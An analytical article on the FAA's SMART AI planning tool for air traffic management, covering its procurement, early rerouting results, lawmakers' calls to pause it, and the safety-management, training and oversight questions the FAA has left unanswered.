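The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States, put an AI planning system into use while European regulators were still drafting their rules for AI. The system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), predicts where traffic and weather will cause congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart. The FAA began using SMART thirteen weeks after announcing the supplier and extended it to the whole country about seven weeks later.

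### From a forecast to a changed flight

Airlines and the FAA often plan with different data and at different times, so they may not discover conflicts between their plans until flights are at the gate or in the air. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer that works alongside existing ones. SMART gives the FAA and the airlines a shared picture of schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace, and updates its forecasts during the day.

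SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including traffic volumes and controller staffing. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and forward recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them.

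Suppose, using invented numbers, that SMART predicts 45 aircraft in one part of the airspace late in the afternoon, when thunderstorms will leave room for 35. It recommends that six flights leave earlier and four take a longer route to the south. A specialist drops one early departure because the crew will arrive late. Local managers refuse two of the southern routes because the sector there is short of staff. That leaves 38 aircraft, and someone still has to find a solution for the three above the limit. All this can happen before the flights depart, so the people involved have far more time than a controller dealing with two converging aircraft.

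### The contract, the costs and the first areas of use

SMART became public in April 2026. The Air Current reported that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was personally leading the project, and that Palantir, Thales and a start-up called Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. Officials also described SMART at a summit in Washington, and according to FLYING's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, they wanted it to predict conditions months in advance. Nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm that far ahead, so the long-range predictions presumably depend on airline schedules and typical weather.

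On 22 June the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence. The FAA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), covers two products. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will be the command centre's new core system, balancing demand with capacity. SMART is an enhancement within FMDS that coordinates schedules and routes before departure. In the announcement, Duffy spoke of beginning to develop the two platforms, while the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, spoke of "commercially proven technology". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company already had a product for airlines but had not run one for the whole national airspace.

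The two published prices cover different things. In April, CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* put the cost of overhauling the entire air traffic control system, including new radars and radios, at $12 billion. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported that the contract with Air Space Intelligence is worth $875 million over 12 years, which averages about $73 million a year. That contract pays for both SMART and FMDS, and the published figures do not show how much goes to each.

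Reports of where SMART would start also differ. In June, an FAA adviser said the first demonstration would focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, as Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. On 21 September, the FAA instead announced a start around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. These accounts are compatible if SMART was adjusting the high-altitude part of flights to and from those airports, but the plan may have changed. The expansion on 10 November covered all 22 centres that handle traffic between airports, which is closer to the June description.

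The system's purpose may also have changed. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the FAA would first use it to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather, but the results the agency announced four weeks later were about rerouting.

### The first results

According to the FAA, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. This amounts to fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of about 30 flying hours. The figures show that people acted on some of the recommendations, but not how many recommendations the specialists or local managers refused, or whether a shorter route for one flight delayed another.

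They also contain no measure of safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a dangerous situation, a problem that affected one in a hundred could easily have gone unseen. When something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its true rate at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 3/180, or one in 60. The flights around Washington also may not represent traffic elsewhere.

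The company has a longer record with airlines. Alaska Airlines has used the company's Flyways tool since 2021 to suggest routes to dispatchers, who make the decision. In NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline credits Flyways with cutting its flying time by tens of thousands of hours and its fuel use by about a million gallons a year. At the ratio the FAA reports for SMART, a million gallons corresponds to only about 2,000 hours, so the two figures may cover different periods. The dispatchers were sceptical at first, but a manager told NPR that they accepted the tool fairly quickly once they saw results. This is encouraging, but an airline dispatcher handles only one company's flights, while the FAA has to consider everybody's, and a route that suits one airline may use airspace that another needs.

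### What the FAA has and has not explained

The table sets out the public record in late November.

| Question | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| What do users see? | A view that combines schedules, weather, flight paths and capacity, along with recommendations | What a recommendation looks like, and whether each office sees the same screen |
| Does SMART give reasons? | Only the kinds of data it uses | Whether a recommendation comes with reasons, alternatives or a measure of uncertainty |
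| Who can refuse a recommendation? | Specialists choose what to forward, and local managers decide whether to adopt it | Whether a controller can reverse a change that a local manager has accepted |
| How did staff train? | No programme | The content, length and timing of any training |
| How did the FAA test it? | A planned 90-day evaluation | The test results, the AI models involved and the standard for success |

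The missing information about reasons matters because the usual argument against explanations, lack of time, does not apply here. Controllers in the ARTIMATION trial feared that explanations would take too long to read, and the researchers recommended keeping them for work such as planning. A specialist considering a departure two hours away has time to read why SMART recommends moving it. Information about uncertainty matters at least as much. SMART could make the same recommendation whether a storm has a 90% or a 55% chance of blocking a route, but a local manager might reasonably accept it in the first case and wait for a newer forecast in the second.

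Accounts differ somewhat on who makes the final decision. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, write that the command centre relays recommendations to controllers to consider, whereas Ryan says local managers decide. A controller who disagrees with a recommendation needs to know which account is correct.

### Objections and replies

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA asking it to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and they questioned the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in 2025. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also warned of automation bias, particularly among overworked staff.

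One signatory, Representative Don Beyer, had talked to Bedford shortly before. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that the conversation had relieved some of Beyer's worries, though evidently not all of them.

Four days after the letter, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their fear that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually describes language models inventing facts, and the FAA has not disclosed whether SMART contains a language model. A system that only makes statistical predictions would fail differently, for example by predicting that a storm will clear earlier than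 it does.

Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace, Shepardson reports. His department added that the system does not actively manage aircraft in flight. The point about controllers is a substantial answer, because a bad recommendation has to pass through several people before it affects a flight. The "dumb AI" point is weaker, because MCAS on the 737 MAX was far simpler than SMART and was still unsafe.

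Many experts outside Congress were also sceptical of how the FAA was introducing SMART, according to *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026). *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) includes critics who argued that SMART would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. The head of the airlines' trade association welcomed the contract in June, but the October letter cites airline officials who did not think the tool was ready to transform operations immediately.

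Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, supports new technology in general. In April, he told NPR (2026) that it would be a "force multiplier" and would not compete with controllers for work, and that they could concentrate on critical work if it took over more of the routine. Bainbridge saw the same division of work as a danger. Daniels spoke five months before the launch, so his comments do not show what the union thinks of SMART in use. The October letter asked whether the FAA had consulted the union at all.

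The FAA did not pause, and expanded SMART on the fiftieth day of a 90-day evaluation that, according to the lawmakers, was meant to come before nationwide use. According to Ryan, the agency's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Expanding early could be defensible if the results were already convincing, but outsiders could judge that only if the FAA published the standard it had set in advance.

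Three days later, a communications failure stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. Officials blamed ageing equipment, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Air Space Intelligence denied that SMART, any of its other products or its integration with the FAA had caused the failure. The FAA's explanation is plausible because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

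On 24 November, 24 House Democrats told the FAA in a letter that they still had no substantive proof that the agency had properly validated SMART before the expansion. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that they asked for a reply by 30 November. SMART is a signature programme of a Republican administration, so party politics may well affect the tone on both sides. But most of the questions are factual, and the FAA could settle many of them by publishing its safety assessment.

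### A planning tool, for now

SMART is better described as a planning tool than as a teammate, because it makes recommendations and people decide what to do and carry it out. In EASA's terms it would be at level 1, below the level the agency calls human-AI teaming. No published description suggests that SMART and its users change roles during the work or keep track of each other's intentions. It also doesn't adapt to individual styles, which is reasonable for a system meant to give everyone the same picture.

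The description would change if recommendations took effect unless somebody objected. FMDS may also bring the tool closer to live traffic, since the FAA plans to use it for local reroutes around severe weather. Specialists, the command centre and local managers would then have less time to check a recommendation in turn.

SMART is a planning tool, but its plans can affect safety. If it routes twenty flights through a gap between storms and the gap closes, controllers have to find new paths for all twenty at about the same time. They remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated while handling the workload the plan created.

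The label also has legal consequences. The White House budget office requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes traffic control systems. According to the October letter, these precautions include testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators. The FAA might argue that a planning tool falls outside the category, but staff would need the same training either way. The lawmakers wanted records of the precautions taken if the Department of Transportation had judged SMART to be high-impact, and the written decision if it had not or had waived any precaution.

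### Managing the safety of a changing system

The FAA's air traffic branch has a safety management system, which is a routine for finding hazards, judging how likely and serious they are, reducing them, and checking that the measures work. The lawmakers asked whether the branch had completed and signed a safety risk document for SMART, whether a named official had formally approved SMART for service, and whether anyone had skipped steps to meet the September date.

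The hazards of a planning system are mostly indirect. The following examples are illustrations, not findings from the FAA.

| Hazard | How it could reach the control room | A way to monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| A data stream fails or becomes outdated | SMART directs flights into airspace that has already closed | Track the age of each stream and warn users about old data |
| Forecasts are poor in rare weather | Many flights need new routes at once | Compare forecasts with events, separately for each region and type of weather |
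| Each office assumes that another has checked | A poor recommendation passes through all of them | Insert faulty recommendations in exercises and count where people catch them |
| Staff lose practice in planning without SMART | An outage causes confusion and overload | Run regular exercises with the system switched off |
| The supplier updates the software | Recommendations change in ways that staff do not expect | Run old and new versions on the same past traffic before release |

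The third hazard is easy to underestimate because several human checks look reassuring. Suppose the specialists, the command centre and the local managers each catch half of all bad recommendations. One in eight gets through if they check independently (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), but half get through if the command centre and the local managers just trust the specialists. The specialists' check is also limited, because nobody can work through 200 streams of data by hand.

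Safety management also has to continue after approval, because the system and its surroundings change. Expanding from the Washington area to 22 centres is a major change, even if the software stays the same. Staff in each region know local weather and traffic patterns that the Washington trial may not have included. A gradual expansion, with a review after each group of centres, would have let the FAA find such differences while fewer flights depended on SMART.

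#### Reporting and learning

Ordinary incident reports could miss many problems with a planning system. If SMART overloads a sector but controllers still keep aircraft safely apart, there may be nothing to report. The FAA would need to record such overloads and link them to the recommendations that caused them. The lawmakers therefore asked whether the agency logs each recommendation and the staff's decision to accept or overrule it. The log would be especially useful if it recorded why staff overruled a recommendation, since the cause could be a fault in SMART, a local constraint missing from its data, or a misunderstanding by the manager.

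An FAA spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in April that the agency was also beginning to scan incident reports with language models and machine learning, partly to find risks at airports that serve both aeroplanes and helicopters. Such tools can find patterns across more reports than people could read, but they can't detect what staff have chosen not to write down.

#### Staffing and safety culture

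Staff are more likely to report problems in an organisation with a strong safety culture, where people habitually put safety first, speak up about dangers and expect managers to act. A control centre's weekend and night staffing can reveal this culture better than a policy document. At Überlingen, managers had for years tolerated a practice that left one controller alone at night.

The most serious allegation in the lawmakers' November letter concerns reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the launch. Nothing published so far establishes that these allegations are true. But even a widespread belief that critics are punished would be harmful, because the specialists and controllers who work with SMART's recommendations will probably be the first to notice a fault in it.

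Late notice does similar damage. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers in the UK learn from colleagues and from experience where a tool is reliable. Staff who hear of a system days before it starts have no such knowledge. Another complaint in the October letter to the auditors is that frontline staff had little or no input into SMART's development. Involving them earlier would have given the FAA a list of local problems to test and given staff some reason to trust the tests.

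AI can also change who feels responsible. A local manager who refuses a recommendation may have to justify the delay that follows, while one who accepts it can attribute the decision to the system and the specialists in Washington. If managers expect to answer only for refusals, they will tend to accept. The FAA could counter this by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as closely as the refused ones and making clear that managers will not be penalised for reasonable refusals.

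Staff shortages make all of this harder. The FAA is short of controllers and plans to hire thousands more, according to NPR. Releasing people for training or for exercises without SMART leaves fewer on duty, and tired staff are less able to question a recommendation. SMART could help because it accounts for staffing and can steer flights away from short-staffed centres. But this could also make the shortage easier to tolerate. A centre that copes only because SMART keeps its traffic low has no reserve when the system fails, so the FAA should set staffing targets for days when SMART is unavailable.
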